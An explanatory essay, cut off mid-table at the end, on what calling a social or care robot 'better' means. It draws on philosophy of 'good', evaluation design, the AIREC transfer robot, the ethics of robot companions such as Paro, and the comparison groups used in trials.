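# What "better" means for AI-enabled robots: setting the goal before judging social and care robots

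## What is being claimed when a robot is called better?

A social robot is designed mainly to interact with people through speech, gesture, touch or expression. A care robot is any robot that people use in caring for someone, whether it helps socially, such as by holding conversations or giving reminders, or physically, such as by lifting people or fetching objects. Interest in these robots is strongest where carers are scarce. Japan's care sector had 4.25 vacancies for every applicant, compared with 1.22 in the economy as a whole, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Az AI által fejlesztett robotok kulcsfontosságúak lehetnek + VIDEÓ* (2025), a Hungarian report based on Reuters.

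Makers, buyers and researchers regularly call one social or care robot better than another, or better than the care it would replace. Whether such a claim is true depends on the goal the speaker judges the robot against. Speakers often leave that goal out, and the claim can then be too incomplete to be true or false.

### The robots and what AI adds to them

In a social robot, AI mostly handles perception and language. Software recognises speech, a language model composes a reply, and a vision model interprets the camera images. News On Japan's *Humanoid AI Robot Demonstrates World-First Gesture Technology* describes a studio demonstration of cinnamon 1, a humanoid from the Japanese company Donut Robotics. The robot conversed and described the lights and cameras around it. The developer billed its gesture recognition as a world first. The AI recognised one raised finger and two, and the robot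 waved at the first and bowed at the second, but the company's representative said these responses were preset for the demonstration.

A socially assistive robot is a social robot meant to help a person through interaction, for example by prompting exercise or calming distress. It relies on the same AI, which may also tailor the prompts to the person. Magyar Hírlap says current systems learn individual patients' routines and preferences, but it cites no test of this.

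Machines that lift or fetch need much less. The ALTA Platform, which the Canadian organisation Bruyère Health piloted, needs no conversation because its only job is to roll under a lying patient and move them sideways between a bed and a stretcher or scanner table. Its sensing adjusts the movement to the patient's position and body orientation, according to the University of Ottawa's *Robotic Platform Eases Patient Transfers at Bruyère Health*.

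General-purpose robots depend most heavily on AI because a learned program, called the robot policy, turns what they sense and what people tell them into movements. One way to produce a policy is to record people. CBS News' *Inside China's relentless race to develop humanoid robot helpers* describes a robotics centre in Wuhan where more than 100 graduates in sensor-fitted gloves and outfits pour water and sort cutlery while cameras film them. One operator had recorded a single pouring action 500 times and expected to need hundreds or thousands of repetitions. Another way is trial and error in simulation, which produced the bed-to-wheelchair transfer examined at the end of this section.

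### Five blanks

The claim "this robot is better" cannot be checked unless we know what the robot is better at, for whom, compared with what, by which measure and over what period. "Over twelve weeks, this robot lowers residents' loneliness scores more than usual care does" includes all five details, so it could be tested and found false.

Whether a robot is better than a human worker can depend on the comparison. The French startup Gobano Robotics claims that its towel-folding robot worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate, but it reached only 68% of a human worker's throughput, according to Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels*. The human is better when measured by towels per hour. If the robot kept up the 68% rate throughout, it did as much in 18 hours as a person does in about 12, which is about half as much again as one worker does in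 an eight-hour shift. But it did about a third less than workers would if they covered the same 18 hours in relays. The verdict also depends on whom the robot is supposed to be better for, since the laundry's owner and the person who now folds the towels have different stakes in the result.

Some organisers write down how they will score robots. The household contest at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing awarded up to 75 points for tidying a living room, 100 for folding clothes and 125 for washing and hanging laundry, with deductions for collisions and dropped items. Tao (2026) reports in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* that if a human intervened, the judges treated the whole run as remote control and cut its weighting to 0.5. Readers can dispute that weighting, but because it is stated, they can also work out who would have won under a different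 one.

### Geach and Thomson on "good"

The philosopher Peter Geach gave the classic argument that calling something "good" is incomplete without saying what kind of thing it is. In *Good and Evil* (1956), he distinguishes predicative adjectives from attributive ones. "Red" is predicative because "x is a red car" splits into "x is red" and "x is a car". One person can see from afar that something is red, a colour-blind friend with keener sight can see that it is a car, and together they know that it is a red car. They could not identify a good car this way, because there is nothing to know about whether it is good until one knows what it is. "Good" is therefore attributive, like "big", whose meaning depends on the noun it describes, so that a big flea is not a big animal.

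Geach compares "good" with "the square of". No single number can multiply every number to give its square, but the square of any given number is fixed. Likewise, the noun that "good" describes fixes what a good one would be, so Geach does not conclude that "good" is vague or a matter of taste. His example of the hygrometer, an instrument for measuring humidity, applies directly to robots. A person who does not know what hygrometers are for does not really know what "good hygrometer" means, only how to find out.

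Judith Jarvis Thomson accepted the argument and extended it. In *Normativity* (2008) she points out that a good tennis player who also plays chess need not be a good chess player, as he would be if being good were a separate property that carried over from game to game. She then adds cases in which "good" doesn't modify a noun, such as being good at crossword puzzles, good for England, good to look at or good with children. In each case something is good in some respect, and saying only "that is good" is informative only if the context makes the respect clear. "Better" also needs a respect, since Alfred may be better than Smith at tennis and worse at chess.

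Not everyone accepts the full conclusion that nothing is simply good. Almotahari and Hosein (2015), in *Is anything just plain good?*, set out a standard objection, that the logical tests show how people commonly use "good" but not that using it without a noun would be unintelligible. James Lenman (2018), in *Thomson on Goodness*, offers a counterexample. When two good people are happily married, he wants to call that a good thing, and he means more than that it is good for the two of them. He may be right. The dispute matters for theories on which the right act is the one that makes the world best. It matters much less for robots, because even someone who believes in plain goodness has to say through which effects, and on whom, a robot adds to it.

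### Why a carer is harder than a knife

Artefacts are supposed to be easy to evaluate. Lenman lists umbrellas, carving knives and lawnmowers as things whose kind determines what a good one is, and contrasts them with pebbles, which may be good for skimming across a pond but have no standard for being good as pebbles.

Robots are artefacts, but the word "robot" gives little indication of what they are for. The American firm FF EAI Robotics sells Futurist, an $89,000 talking humanoid with ChatGPT built in. *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers*, an AFP story carried by The Standard, reports that the company pitches Futurist first as a parenting aide that helps with homework, and that the chairman also proposed it as a bar host and a hotel check-in clerk. Futurist is more like the pebble than the lawnmower in that one has to say what it is good for, since a robot that helps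 well with homework may be bad at tending bar.

The term "care robot" names a job, but that job has many parts. A carer lifts, washes, feeds and reassures people, and notices when someone is unusually quiet, and people disagree about the purpose of this work. Knowing that a knife is a bread knife is enough to tell us what it should do well, but knowing what sort of carer we want still leaves open how much a painless lift counts against a kind word. Shigeki Sugano, the Waseda University professor who leads the Japanese robot project discussed below, told Reuters that he does not think robots can understand everything about care and that he hopes robots and people will work together, according to Magyar Hírlap. On his view, it may be better to judge a care robot as a carer's assistant, which needs different qualities from a carer.

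### From a goal to a score

Suppose a care home buys a talking robot to make its residents less lonely. Turning that aim into a measurement takes several steps, each with its own name.

Loneliness is the construct, the quality that evaluators want to assess but cannot observe directly. The criterion is a stated respect in which to judge the robot, together with the direction that counts as better, in this case less loneliness among residents. The measure is the instrument or rule that produces a score, such as the UCLA Loneliness Scale questionnaire. A proxy is a measure that evaluators use in place of the outcome that matters because it is easier to obtain. Minutes of conversation with the robot could serve as a proxy, since the robot can log them automatically. But a resident may talk to the robot for hours because nobody else visits, so the minutes can increase without any change in loneliness.

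The comparator is whatever the evaluators compare the robot with, such as usual care, a plush toy or a human visitor. If the average loneliness score falls from 50 to 44 among residents with the robot, but also falls from 50 to 47 among residents with usual care, perhaps because spring came, the estimated effect of the robot is (44 − 50) − (47 − 50) = −3 points. That is half the fall seen in the robot group. The comparison is fair only if the two groups were alike to begin with, so researchers in a randomised trial assign people to the groups by chance. If residents chose for themselves, the more sociable ones might volunteer for the robot.

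Researchers also name a primary outcome, the measure they will use to answer the trial's main question, before they see any data. Otherwise, they could measure ten outcomes and report only the one that came out well. If the robot had no effect, and each of ten independent outcomes had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score, so a questionnaire can be sound for one conclusion and useless for another. Residents may give cheerful answers to the staff member who brought the robot, and those with dementia may not follow the questions. Even a perfectly measured three-point fall in the score after twelve weeks in one home would be little evidence of the robot's effect on people who live alone, or of its effect in the second year.

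### What a robot can do and what its use changes

Capability is what a robot can do under stated conditions. Benefit is what its use changes for somebody.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released a benchmark that measures capability. Nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, 13.5 ahead of the next model. The score includes partial credit. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and 90 dishwasher trials ended with five dishes in the rack. Astra was better by mean score in that simulation, but no better than the other eight for a household that wants its washing done.

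A technically unimpressive device can still be useful. Japanese care homes, for example, place simple sleep sensors under mattresses, and Magyar Hírlap counts these among the most practical care technologies in current use because they reduce how often staff have to intervene at night.

Whether a robot's capability becomes a benefit depends on how people use it, so the same robot could lift equally well in two care homes and lead to different results. Developers of lifting robots hope to spare carers physical effort so that they have more time for residents' emotional and social needs. In *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 raises the opposite possibility that once machines take over the physical tasks managers can count, human staff become harder to justify in a budget and the home may employ fewer of them.

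### The AIREC transfer

AIREC, short for AI-driven Robot for Embrace and Care, is a humanoid on a wheeled base. It has already helped people sit up, pulled on socks and scrambled eggs. In November 2026 its developers announced that it had carried a medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) claim in *Into My Arms* that, to their knowledge, this is the first such transfer by a humanoid without human intervention during execution.

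The researchers trained the policy entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards actions that earn more. The difficulty was deciding what to reward. The usual rule for moving an object rewards bringing it closer to its destination, but nearness to the wheelchair is only a proxy for a good transfer. With a baseline that used this rule, only one of five training runs succeeded on the longer of two simulated transfers. Of the other four policies, one carried the simulated person upside down by the ankles, two threw the person into the air, and one flipped the person through 360 degrees.

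Miller and colleagues therefore added guidance to the ordinary task reward:

R_guidance = R_reach + σ · R_path

The first term grows as chosen points on the robot's body approach chosen points on the person. The second pays for moving the person along a roughly sketched path to the chair, and the factor σ switches that payment on or off:

σ = 1 / (1 + e^((d − d₀)/k))

Here d is the largest distance between the robot's hands or lower arms and their matching points on the person, d₀ is 0.3 m, and k sets how sharply σ switches. While the arms stay close, σ is near 1. If the robot throws the person, d grows, σ drops towards 0 and the flight earns almost no reward. With these additions, the simulated robot carried the person in much the same style in every run. The designers thus defined part of what "better" means here, carrying people rather than throwing them, through a formula they chose.

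The physical demonstration was narrower than the simulation. The robot replayed recorded trajectories open-loop, without correcting its movements from what it sensed. The demonstration therefore did not use the policy's ability to react, which is the main reason for using a learned policy. The mannequin was 155 cm tall and weighed 15 kg, and the team had loosely wrapped its wrists together and its knees together to reduce complexity. The bed and wheelchair in the replica bedroom had to stand where the simulation had placed them. The transfer worked with two wheelchair positions, but the same trajectory did not always give the same outcome. Miller and colleagues report both successes and failures but give no count of either. They write that the demonstration shows the strategy is physically realisable but is not a full hardware validation.

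The researchers tested varied bodies and sudden pushes only in simulation, using bodies of 11 to 33 kg, the heaviest roughly the weight of a ten-year-old. They name safety and strength as barriers to lifting real people. A typical neural-network policy comes with no guarantee that it will avoid dangerous movements when the situation changes slightly. They also calculate that holding a 50 kg person at half a metre needs about 375 newton-metres of torque at each shoulder, while AIREC's motors are rated for 220. That calculation puts the person's whole weight on each shoulder, but sharing it equally between the arms would still require about 250 newton-metres at each.

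The claim to be "first" needs equally careful wording. Between 2006 and 2015, the Japanese robots RI-MAN, RIBA and TWENDY-ONE moved people from bed to chair, with a caregiver lifting the legs or making fine adjustments. AIREC works without such help but, unlike them, has not moved a real person. 凤凰网 also reports that RIBA-II lifted a patient "independently" in 2011, which seems to conflict with the earlier robots' reliance on caregivers, although a lift is only part of a transfer.

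According to the site's headline, a care robot has independently lifted an "elderly person" into a wheelchair for the first time. The headline also mentions nappy changing by 2030 and raises the question of whether robot care for old age is now assured. Only the quotation marks around "elderly person" hint at a mannequin. The article is much more careful. It includes the 15 kg figure, the wrapped limbs, the weak shoulders and the lack of validation, and it presents nappy changing as a project target. Someone who reads only the headline will answer "for whom" with a frail human being, but no such person took part.

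| Claim | What the AIREC work shows |
|---|---|
| It needs less human help during a transfer than earlier humanoids did | Supported for a light mannequin in a matched room, on the developers' account of the earlier robots |
| The training method beats the baseline | Supported in simulation, over five runs per task |
| The learned policies cope with different bodies and sudden pushes | Supported in simulation only, within the ranges tried |
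| The policy beats a human steering the robot | Weakly supported: one expert operator could not lift the mannequin robustly |
| It is more reliable than another way of moving people | Untested: no success rate |
| It is safer or more comfortable for the person | Untested: it lifted nobody |
| It is better than a hoist or trained carers | Untested: no comparison of time, injuries or cost |
| Carers gain time and residents gain independence | Untested: nobody lived or worked with it |

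Miller and colleagues address the hoist by arguing that one general-purpose machine could share its sensing and control across many caregiving tasks and could accompany a person beyond the bedside. That is a reason to develop humanoids, but it doesn't show whether AIREC moves anybody better than existing equipment. The ALTA Platform has at least carried patients, who say that it feels like a special stretcher and that they feel more dignity during transfers, according to the University of Ottawa. But it moves people between flat surfaces, and those remarks come from a pilot whose hosts helped refine the device. A fair comparison would put the same people through the same transfer by robot and by hoist. AIREC could not yet be tested this way with most adults because its maximum payload is about 35 kg.

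## Whose benefit should count, and what is care for?

When a nursing home buys a robot, the people it affects may want different things from it. A resident may want to reach the toilet at night without falling, to keep her dignity while someone washes her, or to feel less frightened. Her daughter wants to stop worrying, the care worker with a bad back wants to do less lifting, and the manager wants the budget to last the year. One robot may help all of them, or help one and harm another, so an evaluator has to decide whose gains count before adding them up.

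### What each group wants

Older people and their carers often value different things in the same machine. *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Sirizi, Sabet and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies of robots for people with dementia or milder cognitive impairment. One study concerned a telepresence robot, which lets someone elsewhere see and talk to the person through a camera and screen. People with dementia prioritised medication reminders, pill dispensing and emergency calls, whereas carers and health professionals valued the communication functions, which let them keep watch from a distance. In another study, participants felt that the robot was watching them even when it was inactive. Monitoring that reassures a carer can therefore bother the person being watched. *Care Monitoring and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) discusses monitoring as one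 source of tension between older people, their professional carers and the relatives or friends who help them.

Recent Korean surveys offer weak evidence for the same conclusion. In October 2026 Kim Young-sun, a gerontologist at Kyung Hee University, presented surveys of 104 people over 65 living in the community and 115 nursing-home workers. According to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026), the older people most wanted help with safety, above all checks while they bathed or used the toilet (32.7%), while the workers most wanted help moving people. Among the older people, 41.3% worried that a robot would be hard to use, 31.7% disliked the idea of one touching their bodies, and 29.8% feared that fewer people would visit them.

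The newspaper's account of the talk omits the questions and how the researchers found their respondents. The last two percentages represent 33 and 31 people, so their order means little. The older people lived at home and the workers worked in institutions, which could by itself explain why their wishes differed. Still, many of those asked saw a possible loss of visitors as a drawback, which a safety score would not measure.

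Emmer De Albuquerque Green reports in *How concerned should we be about ‘carebots’?* that care workers in an Oxford project on AI in social care feared for their jobs and pay, and expected heavier workloads and unpaid training. Relatives who provide care at home may mainly want respite.

Lower cost is a different sort of goal because its value depends on how the savings are used. *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) puts staffing at 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, do not object to robots that leave staff more time for residents, but they strongly suspect that managers under financial pressure will cut staff instead.

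### A resident and a robot seal

Even if only the resident's benefit counts, people disagree about what benefits her. Paro is a furry robot seal that moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it. Suppose a woman with dementia becomes agitated most afternoons. When a nurse puts Paro on her lap, she strokes it, talks to it and calms down. Is she better off, given that she thinks Paro is alive?

A hedonist, who holds that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good, will say that the woman calmed by the robot seal is better off. On this view, her mistake in thinking the seal is alive matters only through its effects, such as her panic if the battery runs out in her arms. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, rejects this view with the example of a home that straps residents to their beds and keeps them ecstatic on morphine, which nobody would call good care. But the example shows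 only that pleasant feelings are not all that matters, so one can accept it and still count the woman's calm in the seal's favour.

On a preference theory, her life goes well when she gets what she wants, whether or not she knows it. The robot seal gives her what she wants if that is something soft to hold, but if she wants an animal's company, she only believes she has it. We cannot tell which she wants by watching her stroke the seal, and she may no longer be able to explain. She may also have said, twenty years ago, that she would hate to be placated with a toy. Some theorists count only the wishes a person would have if fully informed. If she were fully informed, she would know that the seal is a machine, and it is unclear how much the preferences she would then have should govern her comfort now, when she does not know. Sparrow adds that people lower their ambitions to suit their circumstances,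 so contentment can be poor evidence that a life is going well.

An objective-list theorist holds that some things are good for people even if they neither want nor enjoy them. Sparrow's examples include health, freedom from pain, satisfying relationships and access to beauty. He adds recognition and respect, which he considers essential to care. People are recognized when others acknowledge them as particular individuals and valued members of a community, and respected when others give their ends the same weight as anyone else's. Both require relations between human beings, so a robot seal can supply neither. But it does relieve distress, and any sensible list would include that relief. Whether she gains overall depends on how much each good matters and on whether the nurse still comes to sit with her.

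The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum would look instead at her capabilities, meaning what she is able to do and be. On this approach, it matters what the calm makes possible, which could differ between two evenings with the same agitation score. On one evening, being calm might let her join the others at dinner or let a nurse dress a wound. On the other, she might be left alone in a corner because the staff know that she will stay quiet.

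To test how much feelings matter, Sparrow imagines a nursing home in which machines do everything. The residents chat and laugh with their robot companions, and no outsider has entered the building for five years. He grants that they may be happier than in an ordinary home with stressed and sometimes curt staff, but he calls the place a dystopia because its residents lack recognition and respect. He extends this judgment to people with severe dementia, whose lives he thinks go better with human relationships whether or not they are aware of those relationships.

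Sparrow and the hedonist disagree here, because the hedonist cannot see how a difference the woman never experiences could matter to her. Sparrow admits that he hopes readers will share his intuition, and the example offers little else to persuade those who don't. He also thinks that most people would be miserable without human contact, but a hedonist could take that prediction just as seriously, since it is about how people would feel.

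### The argument from deception

The Sparrows' 2006 paper contains the best-known argument against robot companions in care. It has roughly these steps:

1. Robots cannot love anyone, befriend anyone or feel concern. They can at most simulate these things, partly because they do not share the frailties, such as mortality, that give human sympathy its sense.
2. When people feel loved or cared for by a robot, it is therefore mostly because they believe, consciously or not, that it has qualities it lacks.
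3. Most of us want to be loved and cared for, not merely to believe that we are. Happiness that rests on such a delusion does not really improve our lives.
4. Delusion also harms us, because we cannot get what we want from the world without knowing how the world is.
5. To deceive people intentionally, even to make them happy, is to treat them as objects to manipulate. It violates the duty, which the Sparrows take from Kant, to respect others as ends in themselves.
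6. It is therefore unethical to put robots in roles where emotional care is essential.

The Sparrows support the claim about delusion with a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Most people would refuse to exchange their lives for a machine's convincing illusions of better ones, which suggests that they care about more than their experiences. The Sparrows also consider failing to see the world accurately a minor moral failure in itself, though it is hard to see how that could apply to someone whose illness prevents her from doing so.

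The Sparrows' argument concerns companionship and affection, a narrower target than it is often thought to have. They accept robots that help staff lift people or carry trays, as long as staffing does not fall. They also agree that, other things being equal, it is better for people to be happy than sad. If robots ever became capable of real affection, the Sparrows would see nothing wrong with substituting it for human affection.

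The Sparrows' claim that benefits resting on delusion don't count is more convincing for some benefits than for others. Friendship consists partly in what the friend feels, so a woman whose only friend is a robot has no friend, however pleased she is. Calm doesn't depend on what the robot feels. A sugar pill can ease pain because the patient falsely believes it contains a drug, and in the same way, if the seal stops the woman from being afraid, her relief is real. Someone who thinks comfort counts can accept everything the Sparrows say about love and still record that relief as a gain.

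The step from "no real benefit" to "harm" is weaker. It relies on false beliefs leading people to make bad choices. For example, a man might stop phoning his friends because he thinks a robot is his friend. That is a serious danger for someone who still manages his own life, but the woman's belief that the seal is alive may affect little beyond how she strokes it.

Many users also know that they are holding a machine. The Sparrows allow in a footnote that such people may enjoy robots without delusion, but they compare this to having an interesting view from the window, which is nicer than no view but a poor substitute for human contact. The comparison supports using robots more than they seem to intend, because homes pay for windows and nobody thinks a view is unethical just because a visitor would be better company. A robot seal that fools no one becomes objectionable when the home offers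 it in place of the visitor.

The Sparrows count unconscious and preconscious reactions among the delusions, so they could reply that even informed users are deluded when they react to a robot as though it cared. But people cry at films without believing that anybody has died. Many users are not deluded if the word requires a false belief. If it also covers reactions like crying at a film, it is far from obvious that causing delusion is wrong.

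None of this helps the woman in the example, who does have the false belief and might forget a correction within minutes. Human carers face the same difficulty. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023) write in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* that carers often need misdirection or white lies. Without these, a resident who keeps asking when her dead husband will be home would hear of his death every day. Carers' use of deception does not make it right, but a strict rule against it would condemn what many carers do as well as the use of the seal.

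It also matters who is deceiving her. A nurse who announces a real seal pup has set out to fool the woman, but a nurse who says "here's the robot seal" and lets it pass when she calls it a darling little animal has not. The designers also bear some responsibility, and Sparrow's later paper treats designing artefacts that encourage such delusions as an ethical problem in its own right.

Another reply is that older people may choose robots for themselves. Sparrow accepts that some would rather have a machine bathe or dress them because they find human help embarrassing, and that others would accept one to stay in their own homes. He answers that people can choose only from the options others have left them. If a government pays for robots rather than better wages, a resident may eventually have to choose between a robot and no help at all. The Sparrows therefore want to ask older people whether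 they would prefer robots to realistic alternatives, such as shorter periods of human care, and not only whether they would prefer robots to no help.

It is uncertain how many residents and relatives share the philosophers' worry about deceit. Bradwell, Jones and colleagues note that researchers have rarely asked the people concerned directly.

### What carers notice, and what they may lose

Deception is one of several concerns that Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) raise in *Granny and the robots*. They also warn that older people could lose human contact, privacy and personal liberty, feel that others treat them as objects, and be treated like children. They ask when older people should be allowed to control the robots. But they think robots could make older people less dependent and give them more opportunities for social interaction, if introduced with foresight and careful guidelines. A robot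 could therefore increase human contact, for example by steadying a man on his way to the lounge, or reduce it by delivering meals to his room.

The Sparrows describe how that can happen without anybody intending it. Many frail people have regular human contact only with those who wash, dress and feed them or clean their rooms. A cleaning robot may clean the floor perfectly but remove the only conversation of the morning, and with it the chance to tell somebody where the chair should go. The Sparrows think losing that chance matters for autonomy, since such a decision feels like one's own partly because another person gives it weight.

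Care ethicists, who start from relationships of dependence, have a way of describing these losses. The political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into four phases, each with its own moral quality. "Caring about" means noticing a need, which takes attentiveness. "Taking care of" means accepting responsibility for meeting it. "Care-giving" is the work itself and requires competence. In "care-receiving", the person responds to the care, and the carer has to be responsive to what this reveals.

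The robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe built on Tronto's work to assess care robots. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) summarises her framework as covering the context, the care practice, the people involved, the type of robot and how care values appear. She replaces responsiveness with reciprocity to stress that the relationship runs in both directions.

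Lifting shows why this differs from testing the machine alone. A robot might lift a man more smoothly than two tired carers could. But a carer who lifts him by hand may notice that he has lost weight or winces on one side, and he can ask her to slow down. Much of this is still possible if she stands beside him and watches his face while the robot lifts him. If she is in the next room with somebody else, nobody is paying attention to him, even though the lift may be just as competent.

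Carers can also lose something. According to Sparrow's summary, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2011 that a world of robot care would deny potential carers the chance to develop important virtues and to benefit from contact with older people. Sparrow finds this plausible but has reservations about arguments of this form. One worry is that residents do not exist to improve their carers' character. Missing the chance to develop these virtues may be a real loss to carers without being a good enough reason to keep a resident waiting for human help.

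Voinea and Wangmo (2025), in *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work*, focus on carers. They use "socially assistive robot" broadly, to include machines that lift or feed people. They consider work meaningful when it is both fulfilling for the worker and objectively valuable. They name four conditions that help make work meaningful: the worker exercises skill and judgement, develops virtues such as empathy, serves a worthwhile purpose, and can fit the work into the rest of her life. They conclude that designers should make robots primarily to support these conditions.

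Robots could improve or worsen each condition. A carer who no longer has to lift residents may have more energy for conversation and may learn technical skills that earn her recognition. But she may also spend the afternoon troubleshooting the robot. Voinea and Wangmo draw on James Wright's ethnography of Japanese care homes, where staff had to set up, move, clean and oversee the robots. Wright observed that a lifting robot called Hug reduced touch and closeness, and that Paro reduced carers' one-to-one time with residents. He described the result as displacement rather than replacement, because the carers were still there but doing other tasks.

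This research shows that robots can improve or spoil care work, but not how often they do either. Voinea and Wangmo also cite evidence that satisfied carers show more empathy and commitment, which suggests that residents benefit when the work is meaningful. But the interests of carers and residents may not always coincide, since a robot might make residents safer and the carers' job duller. Hard care work also doesn't reliably build character. Voinea and Wangmo acknowledge that overstretched carers can become exhausted and less able to empathise.

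### What people in one Swiss nursing home valued

Philosophers deciding which values ought to matter may overlook some that people in a care home would mention at once. Zhong and Schmiedel therefore asked 23 people connected with one Swiss nursing home: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The planned robot would find residents, remind them of therapy appointments and accompany them to the therapy room.

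In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, the researchers first asked open questions about each of the robot's six tasks. They then laid out cards naming 14 values and asked participants to choose the three most important for each task. They also held two 90-minute focus groups. In one, residents watched a real robot demonstrate possible interactions. One researcher coded the transcripts, and a colleague independently checked which values the passages expressed.

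The researchers identified 22 values, including all 14 on the cards. Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality (fitting the robot's behaviour to each resident), trust and safety. Calmness was less expected. Staff wanted a robot that responded slowly and did one thing at a time, because a hurried one could overwhelm residents.

The disagreements are more informative than the ranking. Everyone accepted that a resident may refuse therapy, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her first. Some residents wanted to walk back alone afterwards. One caregiver objected that some residents cannot judge the danger and that their safety comes first. Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then notify the staff. This is their own judgement about how to balance the two values, and the caregiver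 might well think the robot would let the resident go too soon.

Privacy was another source of disagreement. Participants wanted the robot to make personal conversation, but the relatives did not want it to know about the family. Caregivers wanted it to pass on information about residents' health, while the researchers recommend asking the resident for consent. One resident's reason for going back alone was not wanting to "burden" the robot too much. This may have been a joke or a figure of speech. If the resident meant it, he or she thought the robot had needs before it had started work, which is the kind of mistake that worries the Sparrows.

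The counts do not measure how important each value is. Participants mentioned autonomy less often than safety, but as Zhong and Schmiedel point out, autonomy came up mainly when a resident refused therapy, whereas a fall was possible throughout the walk. The cards also suggested 14 values to participants. Because the study included only five residents from one home, it is most useful as a source of criteria that an evaluator might otherwise miss.

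Other groups might resolve such tensions differently. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues about a robot that would use a camera to detect falls in the bathroom. Medical staff worried about the older person's dignity and wanted to respect a request to stop filming, while caregivers thought they needed to observe to do their job. The Korean respondents most wanted a robot for bathroom safety, but that does not mean they would accept a camera there.

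### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Some of these disputes depend on facts. The Sparrows predict that managers will use robots to replace staff. Researchers could test this by comparing staff hours, and the minutes residents spend with other people, before and after robots arrive, and by tracking the same measures over the same period in similar homes without robots. They could also study how robots affect carers' injuries, skills and willingness to stay in the job, and how well relatives sleep.

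Evidence could also show how much the seal's effect depends on deception. Researchers might compare residents who know it is a machine with residents who think it is alive. They would need to be careful, because the second group will probably have more severe dementia, and that alone could change how they respond. If both groups became equally calm, there would be less reason to think the comfort depends on a delusion.

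No trial can show whether a loss the woman never notices makes her life worse, whether her earlier wish not to be fooled should outweigh her present pleasure, or how much of a resident's privacy is worth giving up to protect a carer's back. Learning more facts can change people's answers to these questions, but two people could agree on all the facts and still give different answers.

Suppose the woman with the seal was calmer, the nurse visited as often as before, and the woman's daughter slept better. A hedonist would have no objection left. The Sparrows would no longer need to worry about staffing in that home, but they could still say the woman had been wronged if someone had told her the seal was alive.

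## Better than what?

A resident who strokes a robot seal may become calmer than she was at lunch, than she would be with a soft toy, or than she would be if a nurse had sat with her. These are different claims, and a trial can test only those for which it has a suitable comparison group, so the meaning of a good result depends on what the robot was compared with.

### What each comparator isolates

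Usual care is whatever the home already does. Comparing a robot with usual care tests the combined effect of the robot's movements, sounds and fur, the person who brings it, and the break in a dull afternoon. The result helps a manager decide whether to add the robot to the current routine, but it doesn't show which of these worked.

A plush toy or switched-off robot looks and feels much the same as the working robot but does not respond, so comparing the two tests the robotic functions. Without a toy for comparison, two 2004 studies would have looked like successes for robotics. *Designing Socially Assistive Robots for Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementia Patients* describes one in which 19 nursing-home residents with dementia became less agitated with a robotic cat called NeCoRo, but a plush cat had a comparable effect. In the other, 13 patients responded to the robot dog AIBO about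 as well as to a furry toy dog, and needed less prompting to interact with the toy.

In an attention-matched comparison, the other group spends the same amount of time on a different activity, which tests whether any extra company would help as much as the robot. For example, the trial planned in *Use of a Therapeutic, Socially Assistive Pet Robot (PARO) in Improving Mood* offered six weekly half-hour sessions with either the robot seal Paro or psychosocial activities. If both groups improved equally, the attention might have helped, or both might have improved for an unrelated reason. A third group receiving usual care would help separate these explanations.

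If a robot is meant to replace a carer's time, evaluators should compare it with a human carer. Doing better than a plush toy is no evidence that it can do a carer's work. The robot would have to do about as well as a person given the same amount of time, within a margin the evaluators set in advance. They would also have to measure everything the person does in that time, including noticing that a resident has lost weight.

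Buyers may also need to compare one robot with another. A Paro costs about £5,000, according to *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, and older people in Britain seem to prefer the cheaper Joy for All robot cats and dogs. Other trials compare different amounts of robot use. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* assigned six facilities to sessions once or three times a week. Caregiver burden fell significantly with three sessions a week, but the severity of residents' symptoms did not differ significantly. Since every facility used Paro, the trial could not show whether using it was better than going without.

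### The Australian trial of Paro

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compared Paro with usual care and with a plush toy, which was a Paro with its robotic features disabled. The researchers recruited 415 residents with dementia from 28 long-term care facilities in Queensland. They randomised whole facilities rather than individuals because residents in the same facility might have handled each other's seals. Nine facilities (138 residents) received Paro, ten (140 residents) received the plush toy and nine (137 residents) continued with usual care.

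Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant handed the resident the seal with a short scripted introduction, left, and came back 15 minutes later. In earlier Paro studies, someone had encouraged the interaction, which made it hard to separate that person's effect from the robot's.

The primary outcomes were engagement, mood and agitation. Researchers filmed residents for 15 minutes before a session and 15 minutes during it, coded how long they showed each behaviour or emotion, and subtracted the first score from the second. They filmed residents in usual care for any 30 minutes of the afternoon. Care staff also rated agitation over the previous two weeks on the short form of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, a 14-item questionnaire scored from 14 to 70.

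The table shows the adjusted differences that Moyle and colleagues reported as their main ten-week results. It gives p-values only for differences that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Paro minus plush toy | Paro minus usual care | Plush toy minus usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual engagement (video) | 13.06 (p < 0.0001) | no object to engage with | no object to engage with |
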